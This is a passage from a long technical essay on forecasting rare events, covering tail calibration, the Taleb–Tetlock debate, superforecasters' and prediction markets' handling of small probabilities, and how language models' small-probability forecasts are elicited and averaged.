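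In one of their examples, a forecaster has ordinary calibration but not tail calibration. The outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The forecaster flips a fair coin to choose between two forecasts, one spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the other from 0 to 2. Outcomes land evenly across the upper half of the first forecast and the lower half of the second. Over many forecasts, F(y), the forecast probability of a value at or below the outcome, is therefore spread evenly from 0 to 1, and ordinary calibration looks perfect. But the forecaster's stated chance of exceeding 0.99 is either 0.5% or 50.5%, an average of 25.5%, when the true chance is 1%.

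It is easier to construct a forecast that is tail calibrated but not calibrated overall than the reverse. The forecast only has to be exactly right above some level and wrong below it.

A forecaster can also be right about how often extreme events occur but wrong about how severe they are. Suppose each outcome comes from an exponential distribution with its own scale, and the forecaster guesses each scale at random from the correct range. The average forecast probability of passing any threshold is then correct. But the extreme outcomes come mostly from cases with large scales, which the forecaster has usually underestimated, so these outcomes exceed the threshold by much more than the forecasts implied.

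Allen and colleagues also applied the checks to 81,548 day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. They corrected a weather model's output once with a logistic distribution and once with a GEV. The logistic forecasts' CRPS was about 1% better, but their tails were much too thin, so choosing by CRPS would have selected the worse forecasts of heavy rain.

The researchers judged the GEV forecasts to be tail calibrated, though the formal tests gave mixed results. For rain above 15 mm, roughly the wettest 0.5% of observations, the p-value was 0.83 for severity but 0.04 for occurrence. Above 10 mm, the p-value for severity was 0.01. The tests also assume that forecasts are independent, but one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations.

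Like ordinary calibration, tail calibration doesn't require much skill. A forecaster could achieve it by issuing the correct long-run distribution of rainfall every day. But checking it requires many extreme outcomes. About 400 of the rainfall outcomes should have exceeded 15 mm, and no set of questions about wars or pandemics is likely to contain that many extremes.

### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

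Yes-or-no forecasts leave out how severe an event would be. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who co-led the research that identified superforecasters, disagree about how much that matters, though they first wrote about it together. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) distinguish "binaries", which have a yes-or-no payoff, from "vanilla" exposures, whose payoff varies. They argue that most real exposures are vanilla and that hedging them with binary bets can be disastrous. In a passage reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, they write that a few people foresaw a war among Europe's great powers in the early 20th century, but almost nobody foresaw that it would kill 20 million.

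In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) calculates the size of the error. Suppose an analyst estimates the expected loss from events beyond a threshold K by multiplying the probability of passing K by the loss at K. If losses are normally distributed and that probability is 1%, the true expected loss is only 14% higher than the estimate. If losses are fat-tailed, the ratio of the true expected loss to the estimate approaches α/(α − 1) as K increases, where the tail exponent α equals 1/ξ. When α is 1.16, which corresponds to 20% of people owning 80% of the land, the true expected loss is more than seven times the estimate.

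The probability of exceeding a threshold and the expected loss from doing so can even move in opposite directions. If a lognormal loss keeps an average of 1 while the standard deviation of its logarithm rises from 0.5 to 2, the chance of a loss above 1 falls from 40% to 16%, but the contribution of such losses to the average rises from 0.60 to 0.84. Taleb gives the example of Morgan Stanley, which tried in 2007 to protect itself against a "collapse" in real estate with positions that would gain from a mild decline but lose heavily from a severe one.

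Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, applied the argument to the debate over Covid-19. They cite an estimate that the tail exponent for pandemic deaths is below 1, which would make the average infinite. They regard variables with an exponent of 1 or less as impossible to forecast, and those with an exponent up to 2.5 as impossible to forecast in practice, because sample averages converge too slowly. For an exponent of about 1.13, they write, it would take 10^14 observations to match the gain in reliability that 30 observations give for a normal distribution. Instead of single point forecasts, they recommend estimating the tail exponent and taking precautions, without waiting for more evidence, against threats that spread and multiply. They dismiss the use of forecasting tournaments to assess tails as a "masquerade" that "violates elementary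 probability theory".

The claim that such variables can't be forecast applies to averages, but forecasters can still sensibly give quantiles. Suppose the death tolls of outbreaks that kill at least 1,000 people have a tail exponent of 0.8. The median outbreak then kills about 2,400 people, and the 99% quantile is about 316,000. The average would be infinite without a cap, but an outbreak can't kill more than about 8 billion people, and with that cap the average is about 92,000. About one outbreak in 8,600 kills more than 80 million people, and these outbreaks account for 63% of the average, so the average of any realistic sample would be useless as an estimate of it.

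Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that their program never aimed to estimate tails. US intelligence agencies sponsored the tournaments to improve analysts' judgments on questions that would resolve soon, and the organizers chose events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they have good statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events become rarer. They add that nobody knows how rare events must be before the methods stop helping.

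They also argue that precaution cannot replace probability. People can invent a catastrophe story about almost any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider, so deciding which stories to act on requires at least a rough sense of which are more likely. This seems right, and Taleb and colleagues' own exception for "frivolous risk claims" appears to depend on such a judgment.

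Tetlock and colleagues use signal detection theory to describe the two programs as complementary. Better forecasters catch more real events for a given number of false alarms, and policymakers choose how many false alarms to tolerate. In their rough illustration, when both groups catch half of all events, superforecasters raise false alarms in 16% of the other cases and regular forecasters in 31%. If 10% of cases are real events, superforecasters raise about 3 false alarms for each event they catch. If only 0.1% are real, they raise about 320, and regular forecasters about 620. The superforecasters' relative advantage is the same at both rates in this calculation, but almost all alarms about the rarer events would be false.

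In the latest exchange, *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) denies that the programs are complementary and says that the 2013 paper argued the opposite for fat-tailed variables. Taleb and colleagues also ask whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would affect any practical decision. Tetlock and colleagues had offered an example more favorable to refining probabilities, in which intelligence briefings in the fall of 2019 raise a president's estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. If the briefings contain nothing new about severity, the expected loss rises tenfold however fat the tail, as long as that loss is finite. The change from 15% to 17% raises the expected loss from a conflict by 13%, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how bad the conflict would be.

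### What a ladder of yes-or-no questions can recover

The 2023 paper also contains a formula that helps to settle the matter. For a loss X that is never negative, the contribution of events above K to the expected loss is

K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, from K to infinity.

The answer to a single yes-or-no question gives the first term, which is a lower bound on the expected loss. Taleb and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they conclude that skill at predicting P(X > K) provides no information about the expected loss. The integral adds up the answers to yes-or-no questions at every higher threshold, so asking all of these questions would recover the expected loss exactly. Taleb acknowledges that an infinite series of bets could do this, but objects that it would turn a prediction market into a financial market.

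In practice, a ladder has only a few thresholds. For the distribution from the worked example with a shape of 0.5, the correct probabilities of exceeding 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 are 2.8%, 0.83%, 0.23%, 0.059% and 0.015%. Because the probability can only fall as the threshold rises, these five numbers limit how much losses above 10 can contribute to the expected loss, without any assumption about the curve between thresholds. If we cap each loss at 160, that contribution must lie between 0.44 and 0.86, and its true value is 0.59.

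The answers do not constrain the distribution above 160. For this distribution, removing the cap would add little, since only 4% of the full contribution comes from above 160. With a shape of 0.9 that share would be 68%, and with a shape of 1 or more the contribution from above 160 would be infinite. A forecaster who stops at the top rung therefore has to make an assumption about the tail, just as the flood engineer does.

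The ladder does give some information about the tail's shape. If the tail follows a power law, doubling the threshold divides the probability by 2^α. The answer at 80 is about 3.9 times the answer at 160, which implies an exponent close to 2 and a shape close to 0.5. If the forecaster had said 0.03% instead of 0.015% for the top rung, the ratio would fall to about 2 and the implied exponent to about 1, and the expected loss would become enormous or infinite. By the standard in the earlier example of 0.1% and 0.2%, it would take about 60,000 independent questions to tell these two forecasts apart.

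Taleb's side is therefore right that tiny errors in probability can become huge errors in expected loss, and that a good record on ordinary yes-or-no questions would not reveal them. But an extreme value fit to 50 past events has much the same problem, because the range of plausible shapes is also wide. According to a footnote in the 2020 paper, growing global transportation also makes the historical intervals between pandemics a poor guide to current risk. In that case, judgment has to supplement the fit.

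How much this matters depends on whether the loss has a limit. The bond lender can't lose more than the $100 million it lent, so a probability of default and a record of past losses are enough for a reasonable decision. An insurer that promised to cover all the costs of a pandemic would also need to know how quickly the probability falls as the losses grow. For such cases, Tetlock and colleagues themselves suggest asking for whole distributions and using scores suited to the decision, such as the log score.

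### Combining language models with extreme value fits

In principle, a language model could supply the judgment and a statistical fit could supply the extrapolation. There appears to be little or no published work that combines them this way for real-world events. The nearest examples combine language models with more ordinary statistics. *LEAP* (2026) describes a system in which a model reads one piece of evidence at a time and supplies the parameters for weighing it, and a statistical formula then produces the forecast. *Had enough of experts?* (2024) asked models for prior distributions and compared some of these priors with weather data. It used a normal distribution for temperature and an exponential one for rainfall, neither of which has a shape parameter to estimate.

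Other work uses extreme value theory without a language model as the forecaster. *EVEREST* (2026) adds a generalized Pareto component to a neural network for numerical time series, but only during training. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) apply extreme value methods to the behavior of AI models.

Researchers could ask a model for a prior on the shape parameter. Suppose it correctly estimated the shape for some kind of disaster at around 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. By the formula for the standard error, that prior would provide about as much information as 144 additional excesses, and would cut the uncertainty from a record of 50 roughly in half. A confident but wrong prior would do corresponding harm, for example by ruling out a fat tail that had begun to appear in the data. Researchers could test this by hiding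 the later part of a long record of floods, earthquake damage or market losses and checking whether the model's prior improved forecasts of the hidden extremes. The records would have to be absent from the model's training data, since it might otherwise remember the largest events.

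## How well skilled human forecasters estimate small probabilities

Researchers usually compare language models with superforecasters, but most of the evidence that superforecasters are well calibrated concerns probabilities above a few percent. Good Judgment Inc, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, has published its own figures for the years since the original tournaments. Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*, compared 219 superforecasters with 14,179 users of the company's public website on 108 questions about elections, the economy, Covid-19 and geopolitics. When the public users gave an outcome a probability near zero, averaging 0.4%, it happened 6.5% of the time, about 16 times as often as they had forecast.

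The superforecasters' curve shows no such overconfidence. Karvetski concludes that readers can take their forecasts at face value, but the data are too coarse to support this for small probabilities. The superforecasters' stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 1.4 percentage points on average. With an error of that size, events given a 0.1% probability could happen 1.5% of the time.

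The superforecasters made 59,756 forecasts, but this number overstates the evidence, because many people forecast the same outcomes and each updated almost 11 times per question. Suppose the bin nearest zero drew equally on 100 independent outcomes and none happened. By the rule of three, that would rule out only rates above about 3%, so the curve could not distinguish 0.1% from 1% or 2%. In a bin of that size, the public users' 6.5% would mean that six or seven of the outcomes happened.

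### Precision below 5%

The Good Judgment Project, the research program that identified the first superforecasters, provides a more direct test. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015), in *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, took 764,448 forecasts that 1,718 people made on 288 questions between 2011 and 2013. They rounded the forecasts to the middle of various ranges and measured how much accuracy fell. If people can tell a 1% chance from a 4% chance, then replacing both numbers with 2.5% should make their scores worse. The median changes in the Brier score were as follows, with a positive number meaning a loss of accuracy:

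| Forecasts rounded | New value | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 14% | about 7% | +25% | +79% |
| 0 to 5% | 2.5% | −3.6% (not significant) | +0.4% (not significant) |
| 0 to 5%, last two weeks only | 2.5% | +27% | +325% |

Rounding every forecast below 5% to 2.5% did not significantly reduce accuracy overall. It did so only for forecasts made in the last two weeks before a question closed, when it is often nearly certain that nothing will happen. That loss of accuracy may show only that 2.5% was too high for most of these late forecasts, not that people could tell 0.5% from 2%. The percentage increases in Brier score also started from very small numbers, since the superforecasters' median score on the late forecasts was 0.0002.

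Their average score on the same forecasts was much worse, at 0.119. This suggests that on roughly one question in eight, at least one superforecaster gave a probability of 5% or less to something that then happened. Each question counts equally here, so one stray forecast can have a large effect. Friedman and colleagues also mention that, among all participants, several forecasts of exactly 0% were for events that happened.

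Metaculus has also published calibration data, on fewer questions. *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016) plots the record of the site's better forecasters on the first 48 questions to resolve, and the lowest bin in the plot runs from 1% to 5%. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* covers 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and says that they are too few to show whether the community's forecasts are well calibrated. Even if all 64 had been about independent, unlikely events and none had happened, the record would rule out only the possibility that such events happen more than about 5% of the time.

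### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasts of human extinction involve smaller probabilities and much longer periods. The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Morris (2023) in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's accuracy. Participants forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments.

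The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Extinction meant that no more than about 5,000 people survived. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks* gives these median estimates:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the relevant field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe | 9% | 20% |
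| Extinction | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters' median estimates for particular causes of extinction were much lower, at 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens. In percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave a high estimate for one risk also tended to give high estimates for the others, so their estimates may partly reflect a general view of how fragile the world is.

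The experts were probably not typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which existential risk is a major concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the announcement notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggests that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

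Four months of discussion changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future because they ran little risk of being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

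More discussion might not have helped. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), the institute's research director describes a later project with 22 people chosen for their opposing views on extinction from AI. One side put the risk by 2100 at about 25% and the other at 0.1%. After 50 to 100 hours of work, they had barely converged. Learning the answer to the most informative question they found that would resolve by 2030 was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

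Waiting to see whether catastrophes happen is even less informative. If the risk is constant over time, the superforecasters' estimate of 9% by 2100 corresponds to about 0.12% a year, and the experts' estimate of 20% to about 0.29%. Eight years without a catastrophe would favor the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of only 1.01. Karger says in the interview that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events, and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

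### What the first 38 outcomes showed

Some of the tournament's 172 questions had much earlier deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 that resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated progress in AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

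| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad result alone does not show that the superforecasters' small probabilities are too low. Someone who correctly gives 2.3% to each of 30 independent events has a 50% chance of seeing at least one happen, and people will naturally talk about the one that did. The result is still some evidence, because it is ten times as likely if events given 2.3% really happen 23% of the time than if they happen 2.3% of the time. But about ten other events given 2.3% that did not happen would cancel out that evidence. Judging calibration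 therefore requires the full list of unlikely outcomes the forecasters considered, including those that never happened.

The olympiad result favors the experts by a factor of 8.6/2.3, or 3.7. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65, which would be strong evidence if the outcomes were independent. But faster progress in language models could have produced all four surprises, so the outcomes were probably not independent and the correct factor is presumably well below 65.

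The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on two questions about climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. On these questions the experts seem to have expected more change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

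Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to low-probability events that did not happen. A rule that in effect gives such events no chance will usually score better than correct probabilities on a small set of questions. Losing to the no-change rule is therefore only weak evidence against the forecasters' small probabilities, though it doesn't support them.

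Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend. The superforecaster standard on ForecastBench is also a median, so this matters for comparisons with language models.

The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run accuracy therefore did not show whose long-run estimates to trust, as many people had hoped it would. With so few questions, many of them related, accuracy scores depend heavily on luck, which would hide a modest correlation. More outcomes will be known in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this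 a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Odds, percentages and the effect of asking

The tournament's organizers also surveyed members of the public and found, as a commenter on the announcement points out, that people gave extinction estimates about six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. A drop of that size turns 5% into 1 in 20 million.

People usually see percentages in contexts like elections, where most numbers lie between 5% and 95%, and long odds in contexts like lotteries. The format could therefore affect what respondents consider a normal answer. But another commenter suspected that the examples of very unlikely events shown to respondents mattered more than the odds format. A better experiment would vary the format and the examples separately, and researchers can also run it on language models.

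An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, because most of the experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but the effect could be much smaller and still matter. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 instead of 1,000,000, their 1% estimate for extinction would become 1 in 100,000. The tournament did not test this, so the size of the effect on skilled forecasters is unknown.

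Morris summarizes a pattern that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979: people usually ignore very unlikely events, but overweight them once somebody asks about them. Forecasters are always asked about the event, so we might expect their forecasts of rare events to be too high. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes another reason to expect this, called the end-of-scale effect. When the true probability is close to zero, forecasters have much more room to err on the high side than on the low side. Averaging many people's forecasts doesn't remove the bias.

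Random error can produce both this result and Karvetski's finding that events happened far more often than the public users' near-zero forecasts implied. Suppose a forecaster considers 500 events with a true chance of 1% and 500 with a true chance of 20%, and mistakes a tenth of each kind for the other. The events with a 1% chance then receive an average forecast of 2.9%, which is too high. But 50 of the 500 events that the forecaster puts at 1% have a 20% chance, so 2.9% of those 500 should happen, and the 1% forecasts are too low. Whether a forecaster "overestimates rare events" therefore depends on whether we group events by their true probability or by the forecast, as calibration curves always do.

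### Proposed remedies

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes several changes to how tournaments collect small probabilities. Forecasters would choose their own cut-offs, for example by naming the death toll they think has a 1% or 0.1% chance, instead of picking from ranges that researchers set. They would also draw trees of conditional events, so that a final probability of 0.01% comes from several larger, more familiar numbers. The trees show how forecasters reached their estimates, but errors in the steps still multiply.

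The tournament would use the log score, because under the Brier score a forecaster who declares an event impossible can still recover if it happens. Some people would also penalize underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock reject any change that would reward forecasters for exaggerating. They would rather collect honest probabilities and let policymakers decide how much caution to apply.

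Training is perhaps their most promising idea. Forecasters would practice on chances below 1% in simulated worlds, where researchers could generate as many outcomes as they needed. They would also learn to spot contradictions, such as giving war in the next three years a lower probability than war in the next year. According to the proposal, skills learned in one area are hard to transfer to another, so success in a simulation would not guarantee good estimates of pandemic risk.

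In 2023 the institute announced plans to test some of these methods. Morris describes a study of whether top forecasters can give consistent answers about tiny probabilities, and accurate answers in simulated worlds. If they cannot tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, some advocates of precaution would treat both as 0.001%. Forecasters might also compare a risk with a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. That could help, but the public survey suggests that the choice of comparison might itself change the estimate.

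A reader replying to Morris pointed out that the tournament asked about catastrophe, which requires 10% of people to die, and extinction, which requires about 99.9999%, but nothing in between. Forecasters may have been picturing the loss of 99% or 99.99% of humanity when they gave their extinction estimates. Asking about several intermediate levels might expose this confusion. The institute's post on the 38 outcomes still lists methods for improving low-probability forecasts as coming soon, and the institute does not appear to have published results from that work.

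### Prediction markets as a human standard

Traders may leave very low prices uncorrected, because betting against them ties up almost the full payout until the deadline, and the possible error grows with the time left. If the deadline is a year away and a savings account pays 4%, the price of an event that everyone knows is impossible could stay as high as about 3.8 cents, or 4.3 cents if the exchange charged a fee of half a cent per contract. With a month left, the limit would be 0.3 cents without the fee and 0.8 cents with it. A price of 1 to 3 cents is therefore much more informative about an event's probability when the deadline is a month away than when it is a year away.

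Low prices also tend to be backed by little money. Li, Chaliasos and Xu (2026), in *A Portfolio Underwriting AMM for Tail Liquidity in Rare-Event Prediction Markets*, examined active Polymarket markets in which one side cost less than 5 cents. In 93% of them, a buyer could not get 100,000 shares of that side for less than twice the midpoint between the best bid and offer. Outside the most liquid quarter of markets, even 10,000 shares cost 6.6 times the midpoint per share. With a midpoint of 2 cents, that would be about 13 cents a share, so a trader with strong evidence that an event priced at 2% really had a 10% chance might make very little from it.

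The same paper cites evidence that in several categories of market, low-priced contracts cost more than their past payouts justify. Economists call this favorite–longshot bias, a term from horse racing, where bettors tend to overpay for longshots. A language model that copies these prices will copy the bias, but one that lowers every small price could beat the market on average without using any information about the events.

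Prices above the lowest range can still carry information about unlikely outcomes. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) studies contracts on US consumer price inflation at Kalshi, a prediction market. Separate contracts pay if monthly inflation exceeds 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4% and so on, so the difference between neighboring prices gives the probability that inflation lands between those two thresholds. The study covers 46 releases of the main inflation figure and 39 of core inflation, which leaves out food and energy.

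Market prices for high inflation helped predict when it would occur, even in some months when the market's average forecast was close to professional forecasters' consensus. Traders also reacted to recent forecast errors. When the previous figure was 0.1 percentage points above the consensus, the market's probability was about 4.7 points higher for inflation above 0.3% and about 2.8 points higher for inflation above 0.5%.

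Some of these outcomes are not rare. The typical market forecast had an average of about 0.25% and a standard deviation of about 0.10 percentage points. If it followed a normal distribution, the chance of inflation above 0.3% would be roughly 30%, and above 0.5% roughly 1%. A sample of 85 releases can test probabilities near 30%, but it would contain only about one case of an outcome with a 1% chance each month. Old or mismatched quotes can also make the price for a higher threshold exceed the price for a lower one, which implies a negative probability for the range between them. Angelini sets these negative probabilities to zero and rescales the rest. This makes little difference to the middle of the distribution, but in the tail the correction can be as large as the probability being estimated.

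## How models state small probabilities, and what recalibration does to them

Language models distort small probabilities, and the distortion depends partly on how researchers extract the number. Researchers can ask the model for a percentage, read the probabilities it assigns to the next word, or ask a yes-or-no question many times and count how often it answers yes. Many systems then average several runs and adjust the result with a formula. Each step can change a small probability by a factor of ten or more while hardly affecting the system's average score.

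### Stated percentages

Most forecasting studies ask models for a percentage. A model can write "0.13%" as easily as "13%", but models seem to give round numbers more often. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a finding by Xiong and colleagues that models mostly state their confidence in multiples of 5. That finding concerns models' confidence in their own answers, which was usually between 80% and 100%, so it is only indirect evidence about forecasts of unlikely events. No one appears to have published a count of how often models put such events at exactly 1%, 2% or 5%, although anyone with a benchmark's raw forecasts could make one.

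A model that gave probabilities only in multiples of 5% could not give an estimate between 0% and 5%. The bond lender from the earlier example would hold its bonds uninsured if the estimate were 0% and sell them if it were 5%, so it would never buy insurance, which is the best choice when the probability is between about 0.9% and 3.6%.

Researchers can ask models to round less. For example, *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs models not to "unnecessarily favour round numbers". But an estimate of 1.7% isn't necessarily more accurate than one of 2%, so researchers would have to check whether the extra digits improve the forecasts.

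Researchers sometimes use rating scales that are too coarse to distinguish small probabilities. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) had models rate events from 1, for "extremely unlikely", to 10, and rescaled the ratings to lie between 0 and 1. Neighboring ratings are about ten percentage points apart, so events with chances of 0.1% and 5% would probably both get the lowest rating.

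Software can also impose a floor. In the system that *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes, the tool that submits each run's forecast raises anything below 2% to 2%. If a run reaches its time limit, the floor is 5%. When the true probability is 0.1%, forecasting 2% adds only 0.00036 to the expected Brier score, so the floor barely affects a benchmark score. But a lender that relies on a single run, and insures its government bonds whenever the forecast probability of default is at least 2%, would always insure them, however safe the government.

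Another option is to ask the model for several possible outcomes, with a probability for each. This might help with rare events, because the model has to consider what else could happen and divide 100% among the outcomes. The evidence comes from quiz questions and is mixed. According to *Hearsay or Fact?*, GPT-4 was better calibrated on two sets of questions when it gave four candidate answers instead of one, but worse on a third.

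### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the model must answer "Yes" or "No", researchers can turn these probabilities into a forecast:

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Token probabilities avoid rounding completely and can be as small as 0.0001%, but they may not represent the chance of the event. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, compared them with stated percentages on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, scored worse with token probabilities (a Brier score of 0.265) than with stated percentages (0.157). The researchers explain that the model reasons in writing before it answers, which often strengthens its preference for one answer until the token probability is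 close to 0 or 1.

The reported figures suggest that nearly all the forecasts were close to 0% or 100%. A forecaster who only says 0% or 100% has a Brier score equal to the share of questions they get wrong. Llama's forecasts were on the wrong side of 50% for 27.4% of the questions, which is close to its Brier score of 0.265. A token probability of 0.01% may therefore mean only that the model's reasoning ended in "No".

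Training can make token probabilities more useful. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to revise forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They turned off the small model's written reasoning and read the revised forecasts from the probabilities it assigned to the tokens "Yes" and "No". They could not read GPT-5.1's own forecasts this way. The revisions lowered the average Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1375.

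Researchers can also ask a model for a percentage and look at the probability of each number it might have written. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) describes a system that uses all of these candidates instead of only the most likely one. Its forecasts varied by no more than 1% from run to run. If that means one percentage point, the variation is small relative to a forecast of 40% but could be twice the size of a forecast of 0.5%. Weighted averages are also sensitive to outliers. If a model gives a 90% weight to "1%", 8% to "2%" and 2% to "50%", the weighted average is about 2.1%, and nearly half of it comes from the "50%".

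Limited access to token probabilities is another problem. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) had access to only the five most likely tokens at each position, and excluded cases where the valid answers among those five had a total probability below 90%. That rule is sensible for most purposes, but for a rare event the missing 10% could matter more than everything that was visible. Some models also write "23" as "2" and then "3", so finding the probability of that number required multiplying two token probabilities. A figure like "0.13" would need more steps.

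Stated and token-based probabilities sometimes agree more closely than they did in Dai and colleagues' test. In *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026), the two methods showed similar trends for Llama-3.3-70B on 191 difficult science questions, though the token-based estimates varied more. However, those questions had known answers and did not concern future events.

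### Counting sampled answers

The third method is to ask the same yes-or-no question many times and use the share of "yes" answers as the forecast. With 100 samples, the smallest share above zero is 1%. If a model says "yes" 0.1% of the time, it takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing even one "yes". *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) likewise objects that reliable tail probabilities would take thousands of model calls per distribution.

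The main problem is that the share measures how consistently the model chooses an answer, and more samples would not solve it. If a model assigns an event a 20% probability, "no" is its best single answer, and it may answer "no" every time. The same paper found this kind of collapse when models chose travel destinations. Repeated requests for one destination produced what it calls degenerate distributions, but a single request for a whole distribution produced answers covering 34 or 35 destinations.

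A stated percentage is usually the most practical choice for rare events. Readers can at least see its rounding, while an untrained model's token probabilities can look precise without measuring the chance of the event.

### Averaging several runs

The choice between mean and median can determine whether the bond lender buys insurance, as the earlier example of eight runs showed. A third option is to convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), take the geometric mean of the odds, and convert the result back to a probability. For three runs, the geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three odds. If three runs give probabilities of 0.1%, 0.1% and 5% for the same event, the arithmetic mean is 1.7%, the median is 0.1%, and this method gives about 0.4%.

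Which average is best depends on whether the outlier reflects a real warning sign. Suppose it does in a third of such cases, and the event happens 5% of the time in those cases and 0.1% of the time in the others. The arithmetic mean is then exactly correct. If the runs are instead all based on the same information and differ only through random errors in their log odds, the geometric mean should be closer to the true probability. Researchers could test which account is more accurate with 300 independent questions that showed this pattern, since we would expect about five events under the first and one under the second.

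The usual benchmarks can't show whether the mean or the median of several runs is better for estimating small probabilities. On ForecastBench questions from July 2024, Alur and colleagues found that a single run had an average Brier score of 0.1182. Taking the mean of ten runs reduced this to 0.1140, and taking the median reduced it to 0.1138. The choice of average made almost no difference because most of the score comes from questions where the probability isn't small.

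Murphy compared the arithmetic mean with the average of the log odds, which is equivalent to the geometric mean of the odds. Averaging log odds scored slightly better on ForecastBench, though not consistently. However, the arithmetic mean's Brier score on a question is mathematically guaranteed to be no worse than the average score of the individual runs, while averaging log odds can do worse. If the event in the example happens, the three runs have an average Brier score of 0.966. The arithmetic mean scores very slightly better, but averaging log odds scores worse, at 0.993.

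However, averaging log odds is much safer when a run fails. Murphy's system counts a failed run as a 50% forecast. If four runs give 0.1% and a fifth fails, the arithmetic mean is about 10%, while averaging the log odds gives 0.4%. Leaving out the failed run would be better still.

### Hedging and César Cielo's record

Alur and colleagues argue that language models hedge, stating probabilities closer to 50% than the evidence supports, and suspect that post-training is the cause. Their technical report quotes two extracts from the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model. In one, o3 was asked whether Wikipedia would still list the Brazilian swimmer César Cielo as the world record holder in the 50-meter freestyle on 20 August 2024. The model had information up to 21 July.

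Cielo's record had stood for 14 years, so o3 estimated that the chance of someone breaking it in any given week was about 0.13%, which comes to roughly 0.6% over 30 days. But o3 put the chance that Cielo would keep the record at 97%, and he did keep it. The implied 3% chance of losing it was about five times o3's own base rate.

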